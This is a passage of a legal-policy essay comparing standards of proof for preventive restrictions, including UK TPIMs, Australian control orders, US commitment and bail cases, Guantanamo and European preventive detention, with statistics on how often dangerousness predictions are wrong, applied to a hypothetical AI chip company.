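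In its factsheet, the UK government answered "No" to the question of whether a lower standard would increase the risk to innocent people. It pointed out that the Security Service recommends TPIMs only for people who threaten national security, and it did not expect the number of TPIMs to change much. This answer is hard to reconcile with the government's three scenarios. Lowering the standard makes a difference only when the home secretary has grounds for suspicion but cannot conclude that the person was probably involved. Anyone in that position is at least as likely to be uninvolved as involved. The change therefore increased the risk to innocent people unless no such cases arose, in which case it was unnecessary. The government could have defended the risk by arguing that some of these people would be very dangerous if the suspicion were correct, like the second suspect in the example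 above. Hall accepted that a suspicion standard was lawful, but thought that harsher measures called for more safeguards.

### A standard that rises with time

In *Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Bill Debate*, Anderson (2021) proposed a compromise amendment. Reasonable suspicion would have been enough for the first year of a TPIM, but to continue it the home secretary would have needed to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities. The authorities could then have acted quickly on fragmentary intelligence and had a year to find out whether it was right.

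Delay also makes it harder for officials to correct a mistake. Anderson asked who would want to be the civil servant who recommended ending a control order, or the minister who agreed. If the person then attacked someone, everybody would know who had made the decision, but perhaps nobody would ever find out that officials had kept an innocent person under restrictions. A higher standard in the second year would force them to look at the case again.

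If the standard of proof rises after the first year, there may be little new evidence to consider. Anderson recalled that fresh evidence against people already under restrictions rarely came to light. A man with an ankle tag and no unsupervised phone has little opportunity to plot, so his good behaviour proves neither that he was harmless nor that the order is working. A rising standard would help most if investigators spent the first year following up the original intelligence instead of waiting for the suspect to do something. Some peers objected that Anderson had conceded too much by accepting suspicion even for one year, when the government had shown no need for it. He withdrew his amendment at that stage and promised to reflect on their criticism. A rising standard could also suit AI projects, where an enforcer may have to act before it has finished investigating.

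The minister called the proposed change to a suspicion standard "marginal", while a former Lord Chief Justice found it "completely unacceptable in a civilised society". The Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Act 2021 instead replaced the balance of probabilities with "reasonably believes", the wording of 2011. If Anderson was right about what those words mean, the Act barely changed the standard. It made a larger change to the maximum duration of a TPIM, which rose from two years to five. The government had argued that suspects were "biding time" until the old limit expired, and that gaps of up to 16 months had opened while officials prepared new orders. Anderson had thought the old limit useful because it made officials plan for a suspect's return to normal life, with a job or a course of study. He proposed a limit of four years.

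TPIM powers expire unless ministers renew them, which they can do for up to five years at a time. The powers were due to expire after 13 December 2026. In October, the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) listed a draft order to continue them, and ministers had made the order by 27 November. Such orders normally need the approval of both Houses. They renew the whole power without changing the standard of proof.

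### What happened to the people

Few people have ever been under these measures. Of the 45 people in the UK government's breakdown of control orders by length, 30 were under an order for up to two years, eight for two to three years, four for three to four, and three for four to five. Four people who had spent more than two years under control orders moved to TPIMs when the law changed at the end of 2011. Anderson recalled that they then spent about two more years under TPIMs, so home secretaries had kept some British citizens with no terrorism conviction under severe restrictions for more than five years.

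Three TPIMs were in force in November 2020. Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2025 to 30 November 2025)* that two were in force on 30 November 2025, both against British citizens.

Between December 2023 and March 2025, TPIMs applied at some point to four people, known as TPD, BYK, ABY and KIB. Hall reports that BYK, a foreign national, left the country and the home secretary revoked his TPIM. The other three were British men who had recently come out of prison. TPD had served a sentence for planning an attack, and his TPIM began on the day of his release. He then met, without permission, Syrian asylum seekers whom police later arrested for supporting Islamic State. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison after he admitted four breaches. LXB, the first person from the extreme right to receive a TPIM, got two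 years in prison for breaches involving electronic devices.

A conviction for breaching an order does not show that the original prediction was right, because the order's rules forbid many things that are harmless in themselves, such as owning an extra phone. TPD's breach was more worrying than most, but it does not establish what he would have done without a TPIM.

ABY's case exposed a different weakness, because the Home Office had failed to tell the home secretary important facts before she signed his first TPIM. She agreed that a court should quash it, and then imposed a second. A standard of proof, however high, cannot protect someone if the decision-maker has seen only part of the evidence. Hall accepts that officials can be wrong about national security, and he wants reviews strong enough to expose their errors.

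The shift towards released prisoners makes the 2020 argument over the standard of proof seem largely irrelevant. A terrorism conviction satisfies condition A under any of the standards Parliament has considered. Only the conditions about necessity remain, and those have no stated risk threshold. Hall worries that people may feel the state is punishing them twice for one crime. He raises the possibility of requiring some new or separate terrorism-related conduct before a convicted terrorist can receive a TPIM. But evidence of continuing danger may not qualify as such conduct. Hall gives the example of a prisoner who hides a homemade Islamic State flag in his cell, which could show that he is as dangerous as ever without being terrorism-related activity under the Act.

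### Lighter orders, different standards

Britain has since created similar powers for other threats and for younger suspects, and their standards of proof do not consistently rise with the severity of the restrictions.

| Order | Aimed at | Who decides | Standard for past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary exclusion order | Britons returning from terrorism-related activity abroad | Home secretary | Reasonable suspicion |
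| TPIM | Terrorism suspects | Home secretary | Reasonable belief |
| State-threat measure | People involved in hostile activity for a foreign power | Home secretary | Reasonable belief |
| Youth diversion order | People aged 21 or under | Court | Balance of probabilities |

Temporary exclusion orders control how someone returns to Britain, and can then require the person to report to the police, attend mentoring and give an address. These burdens are much lighter than those of a TPIM, so a lower standard of proof is easier to defend. Hall thinks the lower standard makes the orders suitable for women returning from detention camps in Syria, whose conduct there may be difficult to establish.

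State-threat measures apply the TPIM model to people working with foreign powers. They became available in December 2023, but no home secretary had imposed one by 19 March 2026, according to the Home Office's *State Threat Prevention and Investigation Measures* (2026).

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 created youth diversion orders. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), young people made up 20 per cent of the Security Service's casework in October 2025, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. Police can ask a court for an order against someone aged 21 or under. The court must find on the balance of probabilities that the person committed a terrorism-related offence or behaved in a way that was likely to facilitate one. It must then decide whether the order and each of its measures are necessary and proportionate for protecting the public from terrorism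 or serious harm.

A young person can therefore face restrictions for conduct that was not a crime and was only likely to help someone else commit one. The standard of proof is higher than for a TPIM, at least on paper, and an independent court applies it, but the orders cover a broad range of conduct. Their purpose also differs from that of TPIMs, which are for people the state cannot prosecute. These orders may spare a teenager from prosecution. The UK government cites the case of two boys, aged 17 and 15, who had spread racist graffiti. The older boy received 19 months in custody for terrorism offences and criminal damage, and police think an order might have been an alternative.

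### Australia put the standard on the prediction

Australia also introduced control orders in 2005, but under its Criminal Code a court decides whether to make one, and there is more than one ground for doing so. Under the original law, the court had to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities either that the order "would substantially assist in preventing a terrorist act" or that the person had trained with a listed terrorist organisation. The first ground requires no past involvement in terrorism. The court also had to be satisfied, to the same standard, that each restriction was reasonably necessary to protect the public from a terrorist act.

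The first person to receive an order was Jack Thomas, who had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan in 2001. A jury convicted him of receiving money from al-Qaeda, but in August 2006 an appeal court quashed the conviction because his admissions to police in Pakistan had not been voluntary. Within days a federal magistrate, Graham Mowbray, imposed a control order with a night-time curfew, regular reporting to the police and limits on whom he could contact. Mowbray reasoned partly that the training had made Thomas a resource terrorists could use in future.

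Thomas argued that the constitution did not allow judges to make such predictions, but the High Court of Australia rejected his challenge by five votes to two in *Thomas v Mowbray* (2007). Chief Justice Murray Gleeson noted that courts already restrict people because of what they may do, such as when they refuse bail or order a violent man to stay away from his family. Justice Kenneth Hayne dissented. He thought this task was fundamentally different because the answer would often depend on intelligence that a court could not properly assess, and because the law gave judges no standard for deciding how much protection the public needed. At a retrial in 2008, a jury acquitted Thomas of the terrorism charges and convicted him only of a passport offence.

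The Australian test requires a court to find it more likely than not that an order would "substantially assist in preventing" a terrorist act. Whether this is stricter than the British test depends on what the phrase means. It could mean that a terrorist act is probably coming and that the order will help to stop it, which the police could rarely prove. It could also mean that the order will probably reduce whatever risk there is, which is true of almost any curfew or phone ban on a slightly dangerous person. The second reading sets no minimum level of risk unless the court interprets "substantially" as requiring one.

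The outcome for the chip company in the earlier example would depend on which of the two models the law followed. A law like the TPIM Act would require the regulator to show that the company had already been involved in some prohibited activity. The regulator therefore could not restrict a company that had only bought chips and hired engineers, unless the legislature defined prohibited activity to include preparation. Under a law like Australia's first ground, the regulator could argue that taking the chips would substantially help to prevent the prohibited system, without having to show any past involvement.

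## What do courts require before detaining someone for what they may do?

Judges in the United States, Europe and Australia have all allowed governments to detain people based on a prediction, but they have required proof of quite different things. Their standards of proof therefore cannot be compared by name alone.

### Why American law settled on a middle standard

Texas had temporarily committed Frank Addington to mental hospitals seven times when police arrested him in December 1975 for threatening his mother. She asked a court to commit him indefinitely. At trial he accepted that he was mentally ill and disputed only that he was dangerous. Two psychiatrists thought he probably was. The judge told jurors to require "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and the jury found against him. The Texas Supreme Court said that a preponderance of the evidence would have been enough.

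In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires clear and convincing evidence for indefinite civil commitment, a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. Parties to a dispute over money can share that risk equally, but someone facing commitment has much more to lose than the state. The state also has no interest in confining people who are neither ill nor dangerous, so it is unclear what it gains from a lower standard that leads to more of these mistakes. Burger also worried that jurors might commit someone over a few episodes of odd behavior, which everyone has at times.

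Addington wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court refused, partly because commitment is not punishment. It also expected doctors, relatives and friends to notice a mistaken commitment and get it corrected. It thought that releasing someone who is seriously ill harms that person, whereas a guilty defendant benefits from an acquittal. Its most practical reason was the uncertainty of psychiatric diagnosis, because of which a state might never be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was mentally ill and likely to be dangerous.

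That last reason is weak. If experts cannot tell who is dangerous, a court should hesitate to confine people on their word, but a lower standard makes that easier. The reason is also weak because the question is whether violence is "likely", and a state can sometimes prove a chance of violence beyond reasonable doubt. Eight states had already written the criminal standard into their commitment statutes. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article revisiting the case, argues that the Court should have required that standard nationwide and left the unreliability of psychiatry to experts and legislators.

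The argument that mistakes can be corrected is better, but it depends on someone being willing to authorize the release. The argument that detention serves the patient's own interests applies only to people who are ill, so it does not cover the managers of the chip company.

Burger admitted that the practical effect of the different standards might be impossible to know, and the Court had found no study comparing all three. In an experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton six years later, changing the verbal definition of the standards made no difference to verdicts.

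### Bail, and the search for something milder

A 1984 federal law allows a judge to detain a defendant before trial if the government proves by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release will "reasonably assure" the safety of other people. A judge detained Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro under this law after federal prosecutors charged them in 1986. Prosecutors described Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and Cafaro as one of its captains. Their evidence came largely from wiretaps, which Cafaro dismissed as "tough talk".

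The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987) upheld pretrial detention under the Bail Reform Act of 1984. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that Congress meant detention to protect the public, not to punish, and that it was not excessive for that purpose. The law covered only serious charges, such as violent crimes and major drug offences, and trial deadlines limited how long detention could last. The government also had to show probable cause to believe that the defendant had committed the crime charged, so it could not detain someone on a prediction alone.

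The judge must decide whether a curfew, a bond or supervision would reasonably assure safety if the defendant were released, not whether the defendant will probably commit another crime. The law does not define "reasonably". If a judge thinks a 10 per cent chance of serious violence is too high for reasonable assurance, clear and convincing evidence of an 11 per cent risk would justify detention. The high standard of proof therefore does more to protect people whom a milder restriction could control than people whose risk is low.

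Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, and at night. He argued that if restrictions meant to prevent crime never count as punishment, Congress could impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on anyone without a job. Unlike the curfew, the bail law applied only to people already charged with serious crimes and required evidence that each of them posed a threat. But the statute set those limits, and Marshall was right that they do not follow from the distinction between prevention and punishment.

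He also found the facts of the case odd. Before the Court ruled, another judge had sentenced Salerno to 100 years in prison on separate charges. The government had persuaded one judge that no conditions could make Cafaro safe to release, but had agreed to release him on a $1 million bond after he became an informant.

### Sex offenders who have served their sentences

Leroy Hendricks had sexually abused children since 1955 whenever he was not confined. In 1994, shortly before his release from a Kansas prison, the state asked a court to commit him under a new law on "sexually violent predators". He testified that he could not control the urge to abuse children when under stress, and that only his death would guarantee he never did it again.

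The Kansas law required the state to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person convicted of or charged with a sexually violent offence had a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder that made him likely to commit more such offences. To keep him for longer than a year, the state had to meet the same standard again. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law as a civil measure by five votes to four in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). The majority said that a state could confine a dangerous person even if no treatment existed, and compared this to quarantining someone with an incurable infectious disease.

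The Court also said that dangerousness alone is ordinarily not enough for indefinite commitment. It had approved such laws when they required something more, such as mental illness. Five years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the justices explained that, as part of this additional element, a state must prove that an offender has "serious difficulty" controlling his behaviour, but not that he has no control at all. *Construing Crane* explains that this is in addition to what the commitment statutes require, including a mental disorder and a likelihood of further sexual violence.

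The justices wanted to separate these offenders from other dangerous people, whom the state should deal with through criminal law. Otherwise, they feared, commitment would become another way to punish people or deter the public. The distinction makes sense if most dangerous people can respond to the threat of prison. The chip company's managers presumably can, so an American court could not commit them under this reasoning, however likely they were to build the prohibited system. The reasoning is harder to accept when deterrence fails and the crime is a catastrophe, because a prosecution afterwards would do little good.

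Kansas chose the criminal standard, though the Constitution did not require it. A 2006 federal law requires only clear and convincing evidence to hold "sexually dangerous" prisoners after their sentences end. Two men with the same history can therefore face the same indefinite confinement under different standards, depending on whether they are leaving a Kansas or a federal prison.

### Predictions that psychiatrists disowned

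A strict standard also offers little protection if jurors believe an overconfident witness. Thomas Barefoot murdered a Texas police officer. Before he could be sentenced to death, the jury had to find beyond reasonable doubt that there was "a probability" he would commit more violent crimes and remain a threat to society. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered hypothetical questions about a man with his history. One, James Grigson, put the chance of further violence at 100 per cent.

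In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to predict dangerousness in court, although the American Psychiatric Association had told it that such predictions were too unreliable to use. The Court had already held that jurors could predict dangerousness without expert help, so it saw little sense in excluding psychiatrists. It also feared that a ban would call into question the predictions that judges and officials make when they decide on bail, sentences, parole and civil commitment. It acknowledged an expert's estimate that psychiatrists were wrong two times out of three, but noted that nobody claimed they were always wrong, "only most of the time". It trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad predictions.

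Barefoot had called no expert at his trial. Texas law at the time allowed a poor defendant $500 for investigation and expert witnesses together, too little to pay for much of a rebuttal to Grigson. The Court's point about bail and parole is also insufficient, because if the same weak evidence supports several kinds of decision, a court might reasonably examine all of them more closely. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling the Court's most widely criticised criminal procedure decision of modern times.

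The standard was also easier to meet than "beyond reasonable doubt" suggests, because the law did not say how large "a probability" had to be. A juror could be certain that Barefoot posed some risk, as almost anyone would be about a man who had just killed a police officer.

### Guantanamo: a low standard for a different question

The United States has held some men at Guantanamo Bay for more than 20 years without charge. To justify a detention in court, the government has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the detainee was part of, or substantially supported, al-Qaeda, the Taliban or an associated force. It does not have to show that he will attack anyone if released.

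Federal trial judges settled on the preponderance standard in 2008. In *Al-Adahi v. Obama* (2010), the D.C. Circuit questioned whether the Constitution required even that much, pointing out that the government had needed only "some evidence" in older deportation cases. The court assumed that the preponderance standard applied because both sides had accepted it.

Mohammed Al-Adahi was a Yemeni security guard who travelled to Afghanistan in the summer of 2001. He met Osama bin Laden twice, stayed at a guesthouse for al-Qaeda recruits and spent seven to ten days at a training camp, which he said had expelled him for smoking. The trial judge considered these facts one at a time, found that none was enough to justify detention, and ordered his release. The D.C. Circuit reversed, saying the judge had failed to understand conditional probability. A visitor to Afghanistan who stayed at the guesthouse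 was more likely than other visitors to be a recruit, and more likely still if he also went to the camp.

The appeals court was right about the mathematics, but facts with a common cause add less to one another as evidence, as with the air-raid sightings in the English child cases. Al-Adahi's sister had married a close associate of bin Laden, and Al-Adahi had brought her to Afghanistan to join her husband. The marriage could explain why Al-Adahi met bin Laden, but it less obviously explains his training with rocket-propelled grenades.

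Later rulings kept the preponderance standard, but it remained in dispute. In *Hussain v. Obama*, the D.C. Circuit majority (2013) said the court had never "required" the standard, while a concurring judge complained that the court had not always followed it. Brookings (2016) reported that detainees asked for a higher standard and appeals judges hinted at a lower one. It also found that the court's rulings had made the government's task easier in practice without changing the standard's name.

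In *Al-Hela v. Biden* (2023), Abdulsalam al-Hela, a Yemeni brought to Guantanamo in 2004, argued that *Addington* entitled him to clear and convincing evidence. The full D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the constitutional guarantee of due process protects Guantanamo detainees, but held that a preponderance of the evidence would be enough if it does. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court had refused to make patients share the risk of error equally with the state because they had more to lose. Judge Robert Wilkins answered that wrongly releasing an enemy fighter could do far more harm than wrongly releasing a typical psychiatric patient, so it was fair for al-Hela to share the risk "nearly equally" with American society. He added that military regulations had long used the preponderance standard to decide who was an enemy combatant.

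The court justified a low standard by the danger of releasing an enemy fighter, but the government never had to prove that al-Hela was still dangerous. In June 2021, a government review board had concluded that his detention was no longer necessary to guard against a significant threat. The D.C. Circuit sent that issue back to the trial court. The United States transferred him to Oman in January 2025.

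The rules of evidence also made the standard easier to meet. The trial judge accepted anonymous second-hand reports when he thought them reliable, and presumed that government documents accurately recorded what a source had said, though not that the source had told the truth. Al-Hela could not see the secret evidence. His lawyers, who had security clearances, saw most of it, but a handful of documents were shown only to the judge. A 55 per cent belief deserves less weight when the detainee has not been able to see and answer the evidence behind it.

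### Europe: which crime, when and against whom?

The European Convention on Human Rights lists the only grounds on which a state may detain someone, and being dangerous is not one of them. The European Court of Human Rights therefore first asks whether a detention fits a listed ground. The relevant grounds allow detention after a criminal conviction, for "unsound mind", or when it is reasonably considered necessary to prevent the person from committing an offence.

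The European court has read the third of these narrowly, so a convincing prediction is not always enough to permit detention. In *M v Germany* (2009), a German court had convicted a man of attempted murder and robbery in 1986 and sentenced him to five years in prison, to be followed by preventive detention, which the law then limited to ten years. Parliament abolished the limit in 1998, and the authorities kept him after the ten years ran out in 2001. The European court found this unlawful. His original conviction could not justify the extra time, because he would have gone free if the law had not changed. The need to prevent offences could not justify it either, because the authorities could not say precisely enough what he would do, where, when or to whom. The court also considered the detention a penalty, partly because he was living in an ordinary prison and was treated much like other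 inmates, so extending it broke the ban on retrospective punishment.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court responded in May 2011 by declaring the country's whole system of preventive detention unconstitutional. It gave parliament two years to write a new one, and in the meantime set a strict test for people whose detention the state had imposed or extended retrospectively. The authorities could keep them only if they had a mental disorder and specific circumstances in their character or behaviour showed a high danger of the most serious violent or sexual crimes. Courts had to release the others by the end of 2011. The judges reasoned that such a detainee makes a special sacrifice for the public, because he has already served his punishment and the state is holding him only because of a prediction. They concluded that his life in detention must be clearly better than a prisoner's and must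 include therapy aimed at his release.

The German test is strict about what must be proved. It specifies how grave the predicted crime and how high the danger must be, and it requires individualised evidence.

In *Ilnseher v Germany* (2018), the European court accepted a detention under the new system on the ground of unsound mind. The applicant had killed a woman jogger in 1997, when he was 19. Near the end of his ten-year sentence, the authorities sought to detain him further. German courts later found that he suffered from sexual sadism and that there was a high risk he would kill again. The European court also decided that the detention was not a penalty once he had moved to a new centre that offered treatment. His conditions there were better than M's, but he could still be held for the rest of his life.

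The other important ruling of 2018, *S., V. and A. v Denmark*, concerned three men whom Danish police detained in Copenhagen during a football match between Denmark and Sweden. The police expected the men to start fights between rival fans, and released them without charge after more than seven hours. Earlier European rulings had suggested that police could detain someone to prevent an offence only as part of criminal proceedings. The court dropped that condition because it would have stopped police from briefly removing troublemakers from a crowd.

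It still required the authorities to show that the person would "in all likelihood" have taken part in a specific offence if police had not stepped in. The offence must endanger life or physical safety, or threaten serious damage to property. The authorities must release the person once the danger has passed, normally within hours. A regulator that expected the chip company to build a prohibited system at some point next year would fail this test, because it could not say when the offence would happen.

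### Australia's "high degree of probability"

In June 2003, as Robert Fardon neared the end of a 14-year sentence for rape and other offences, Queensland passed a law allowing its Supreme Court to keep dangerous sex offenders in prison after their sentences ended. The court had to find an "unacceptable risk" that the prisoner would commit a serious sexual offence if released. The evidence had to be cogent, and the court had to be satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that it was strong enough to justify the decision.

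The High Court of Australia upheld the law in *Fardon v Attorney-General* (2004). The main question was whether a state parliament could give this task to judges without damaging the independence of the courts. The majority thought it could, since judges would hear evidence, apply a legal test and remain free to refuse. The only dissenter, Justice Michael Kirby, objected that predictions of dangerousness were unreliable and that keeping a man in the same prison after his sentence amounted to punishing him again. In 2010 the United Nations Human Rights Committee largely agreed with Kirby and found Fardon's detention arbitrary.

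The risk that must be proved may be small, even though the standard of proof sounds close to the criminal one. A New South Wales law on high-risk offenders states explicitly that a risk can be unacceptable without being more likely than not. If a judge treats a 10 per cent chance of rape as unacceptable and takes a high degree of probability to mean 80 per cent, the law permits detention when the overall probability of rape is as low as 8 per cent.

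The national parliament used a similar test for convicted terrorists. After their sentences ended, a court could detain them for up to three more years at a time if it was satisfied to a high degree of probability that they posed an unacceptable risk of committing a serious terrorism offence, and that nothing less restrictive would work. Abdul Nacer Benbrika had led a terrorist organisation in Melbourne, and his 15-year sentence ended in November 2020. In *Minister for Home Affairs v Benbrika* (2021), the High Court upheld the scheme by five votes to two. Australia's constitution generally allows the national government to detain people only as punishment after a finding of guilt, but the majority recognised an exception for protecting the public from serious harm and compared it to confining people who are mentally ill or infectious. Justice Stephen Gageler dissented because the scheme covered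 some offences that were several steps away from any attack.

The court did, however, reject a milder restriction in *YBFZ v Minister for Immigration* (2024). A year earlier it had ruled that the government could not keep non-citizens in immigration detention when there was no real prospect of deporting them. The government released them with ankle tags and night-time curfews. The rules required the minister to impose both unless satisfied that they were not reasonably necessary to protect the community, which effectively put the burden of proof on the person wearing the tag. The judges struck the rules down by five votes to two as punishment, which only a court may impose. The government immediately replaced them with rules that require the minister to be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the person poses a substantial risk of seriously harming the community by committing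 a serious crime.

### Does the standard rise with severity?

It seems natural that harsher restrictions should need stronger proof. Everyday American law roughly follows this rule in its standards for pat-downs, arrests and convictions. The reason, according to *Addington*, is that a mistake harms the individual more when the restriction is harsher.

The rule does not hold across these cases. Kansas and the federal government use different standards for the same confinement. European police must show that an offence would "in all likelihood" have happened before they hold a football fan for an afternoon, while the American government could hold al-Hela for two decades after showing that he had more likely than not supported the enemy. If the federal judges in McCauliff's survey are typical, the standard for detention at Guantanamo is about 20 percentage points lower than the one for committing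 a psychiatric patient.

The best defence of the Guantanamo standard is that the severity of the harm matters as well as its probability. A terrorist attack can be much worse than the violence expected from one patient, so a mistaken release can do more harm. This is sound, but Australia also feared terrorism and still required a forecast about the individual and a high degree of probability, the same words that Queensland uses for sex offenders. At Guantanamo, the size of the possible harm lowers the standard for every detainee, including a minor supporter who would have been no more dangerous than Addington.

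War probably explains more than the calculation does. In *Salerno*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed earlier cases in which it had let the government detain enemy nationals in wartime without judicial review, and had rejected a claim by a man whom a governor had jailed without probable cause during an insurrection. In those cases the judges largely left the decision to the executive. Courts reviewing Guantanamo detentions examine the evidence themselves but still defer somewhat to the executive. British judges reviewing control orders similarly deferred to the home secretary's view of the danger.

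Courts have more consistently required something besides the prediction. Every form of long detention described here requires a conviction, a criminal charge, a mental disorder or membership of an enemy force. Only the Danish police could detain people who met none of these conditions, and only for hours. The extra requirement limits how many people can be detained because of a mistaken prediction, which a standard of proof cannot do when the risk threshold is low or undefined.

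The table runs roughly from the mildest restriction to the harshest.

| Restriction | What the authority must show | Standard | Court's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curfew and ankle tag for released non-citizens, Australia (*YBFZ*, 2024) | Nothing, as the minister had to impose them unless satisfied that they were unnecessary | None | Struck down, because only courts may punish |
| Police detention for hours, Denmark (*S., V. and A.*, 2018) | The person would have taken part in a specific, serious offence | "In all likelihood" | Police must be able to stop imminent violence |
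| Detention before trial, US (*Salerno*, 1987) | No release conditions would reasonably assure safety, plus probable cause for the crime charged | Clear and convincing evidence | Detention is preventive, short and limited to serious charges |
| Psychiatric commitment, US (*Addington*, 1979) | Mental illness and danger to self or others | Clear and convincing evidence | The individual has more to lose than the state, but psychiatry is too uncertain for the criminal standard |
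| Detention of sex offenders after sentence, Queensland (*Fardon*, 2004) | Unacceptable risk of a serious sexual offence | High degree of probability | Judges apply a legal test and may refuse |
| Detention of terrorists after sentence, Australia (*Benbrika*, 2021) | Unacceptable risk of a serious terrorism offence, with no milder measure effective | High degree of probability | Protecting the public from serious harm is not punishment |
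| Retrospective preventive detention, Germany (Constitutional Court, 2011) | High danger of the gravest violent or sexual crimes, plus a mental disorder | Specific circumstances in the person or conduct | The detainee has served his punishment and makes a special sacrifice |
| Commitment of sex offenders, Kansas (*Hendricks*, 1997; *Crane*, 2002) | Likely sexual violence, caused by a disorder that seriously impairs control | Beyond reasonable doubt, chosen by the state | Criminal law should deal with people who can control themselves |
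| Military detention, Guantanamo (*Al-Hela*, 2023) | Membership or substantial support of enemy forces, with no forecast needed | Preponderance of the evidence | Wrongly releasing an enemy fighter could do great harm |
| Death sentence, Texas (*Barefoot*, 1983) | "A probability" of further violent crime, after a murder conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Jurors can judge unreliable experts for themselves |

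## How often are predictions of dangerous conduct wrong?

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actors, or 1 per cent, would commit a violation if left alone. A test flags 90 per cent of those 100 and clears 95 per cent of the other 9,900, which makes it more accurate than most tools for predicting human conduct. It therefore flags 90 dangerous actors and 495 harmless ones, 585 in all. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged actors who would commit a violation, is about 15 per cent.

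The effect of the base rate is easier to follow in odds. The odds that an actor is dangerous before the test depend on the population, and here they are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by a number that depends on the test. This test flags 90 per cent of dangerous actors and 5 per cent of harmless ones, so the number is 18 and the odds become 18 to 99.

| Base rate | Dangerous actors flagged, out of 10,000 | Harmless actors flagged | Positive predictive value |
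|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,250 | 375 | 86% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | about 500 | 0.2% |

A flag from this test meets the balance of probabilities only if at least one in 19 of the actors tested is dangerous. At least one in seven must be dangerous for the flag to have a 75 per cent chance of being correct, the level that American judges on average equate with clear and convincing evidence. At least one in three must be dangerous for that chance to reach 90 per cent.

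If two independent tests both flagged a person, each flag would multiply the odds by 18, and together they would raise the probability from 1 per cent to 77 per cent. A second expert who reads the same file as the first adds much less evidence than a second independent test.

### People released despite the warnings

An authority can find out how often its predictions of dangerous conduct are wrong only if some of the people it considers dangerous go free. Courts have occasionally forced authorities to let such people go.

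New York kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for mentally ill prisoners after his prison sentence for assault ended. In 1966 the US Supreme Court held that the state had denied him the safeguards it gave other people facing commitment. New York then moved 967 patients in a similar position from two high-security hospitals to ordinary psychiatric ones. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years and reported in *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974) that about 20 per cent behaved violently in that time and only 26 patients went back to a secure hospital.

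Steadman and Cocozza also studied 98 of the patients after they returned to the community, 14 of whom became violent. The best rule they found for picking out those 14 was to select patients under 50 with serious criminal records. It identified 11 of them, along with 25 patients who had not been violent. Even though the rule was chosen with knowledge of the outcomes, it was wrong about roughly two-thirds of the people it selected, the same error rate that an expert estimated for psychiatrists in *Barefoot*.

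The Baxstrom figures do not directly test individual forecasts, because the state had kept these patients without reassessing each one, and because the ordinary hospitals continued to treat and supervise them.

Germany provides a closer test. In the 2000s, prisons and prosecutors asked courts to keep certain prisoners beyond their sentences, and experts often agreed that these prisoners were highly dangerous. But the law required facts that had first come to light during imprisonment, so judges refused many applications even when a prisoner had seemed dangerous from the start. Alex (2015), in *Risikofaktoren für gravierende Rückfalldelinquenz*, reports on 121 people released for this reason between 2002 and 2009. The Bochum University project he worked on checked their criminal records in 2012 or 2013.

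By then 63 of the 121, or 52 per cent, had a new conviction, but only 19, or 16 per cent, had committed a serious violent or sexual crime. One of the 19 had committed rape and attempted murder. According to Alex, other research found about the same rate among prisoners released in the ordinary way. The experts' ratings of dangerousness did not distinguish the 19 from the other 102. The gravity of their earlier convictions did, though it was still a poor guide. At their original trials, 74 of the 121 had already met the formal conditions for preventive detention, and 17 of those 74 later committed a serious crime. Alex writes that detaining all 74 would have "sacrificed" 57 people to prevent the crimes of the other 17. He also cites research that found even less reoffending among people freed after *M v Germany*.

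In Washington State, a committee reviews sex offenders before release and refers the most dangerous to prosecutors, who decide whether to seek civil commitment. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Six-Year Follow-Up of 135 Released Sex Offenders Recommended for Commitment* (2007), by Cheryl Milloy, covers people whom the committee or another agency referred between 1990 and 1999 but whom prosecutors did not seek to commit. Within six years, 31 of the 135, or 23 per cent, had been convicted of a new sexual felony. Adding other violent felonies raised the total to 45 people, or 33 per cent.

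The referrals identified a group with a much higher risk than usual, but they were still wrong about most of its members. Of 4,091 sex offenders who entered the community in Washington between 1994 and 1998, 2.7 per cent had a new conviction for a sexual felony within five years. The rate among the people in Milloy's study was more than eight times as high, but 77 per cent of them had no such conviction.

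The 77 per cent figure probably overstates the error rate, since victims do not report every sexual offence and prosecutors cannot prove every report. If courts convicted only half of those who committed a new sexual felony, the true reoffending rate would be 46 per cent. Prosecutors had presumably already taken the strongest cases to court, so the people left in the study were less dangerous. The state also committed eight of the 135 after a later referral, which shortened their time at liberty.

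Reconviction also varied with age. Five of the nine people under 25 had a new conviction for a sexual felony, but none of the 16 aged 50 or over did. A prediction that is right when a man is 24 may be wrong by the time he is 50, which is a reason to review long confinement regularly.

### How accurate are risk tools?

Many assessors now use structured tools, which score people on factors such as age, criminal record and drug use. A 2012 review of these tools in the *BMJ*, by Seena Fazel and colleagues, covered 24,827 people in 73 samples. About 24 per cent of them offended during an average follow-up of roughly four years. Typically, 41 per cent of the people whom a violence tool classed as risky went on to commit violence. For tools that predict sexual offending, the figure was 23 per cent.

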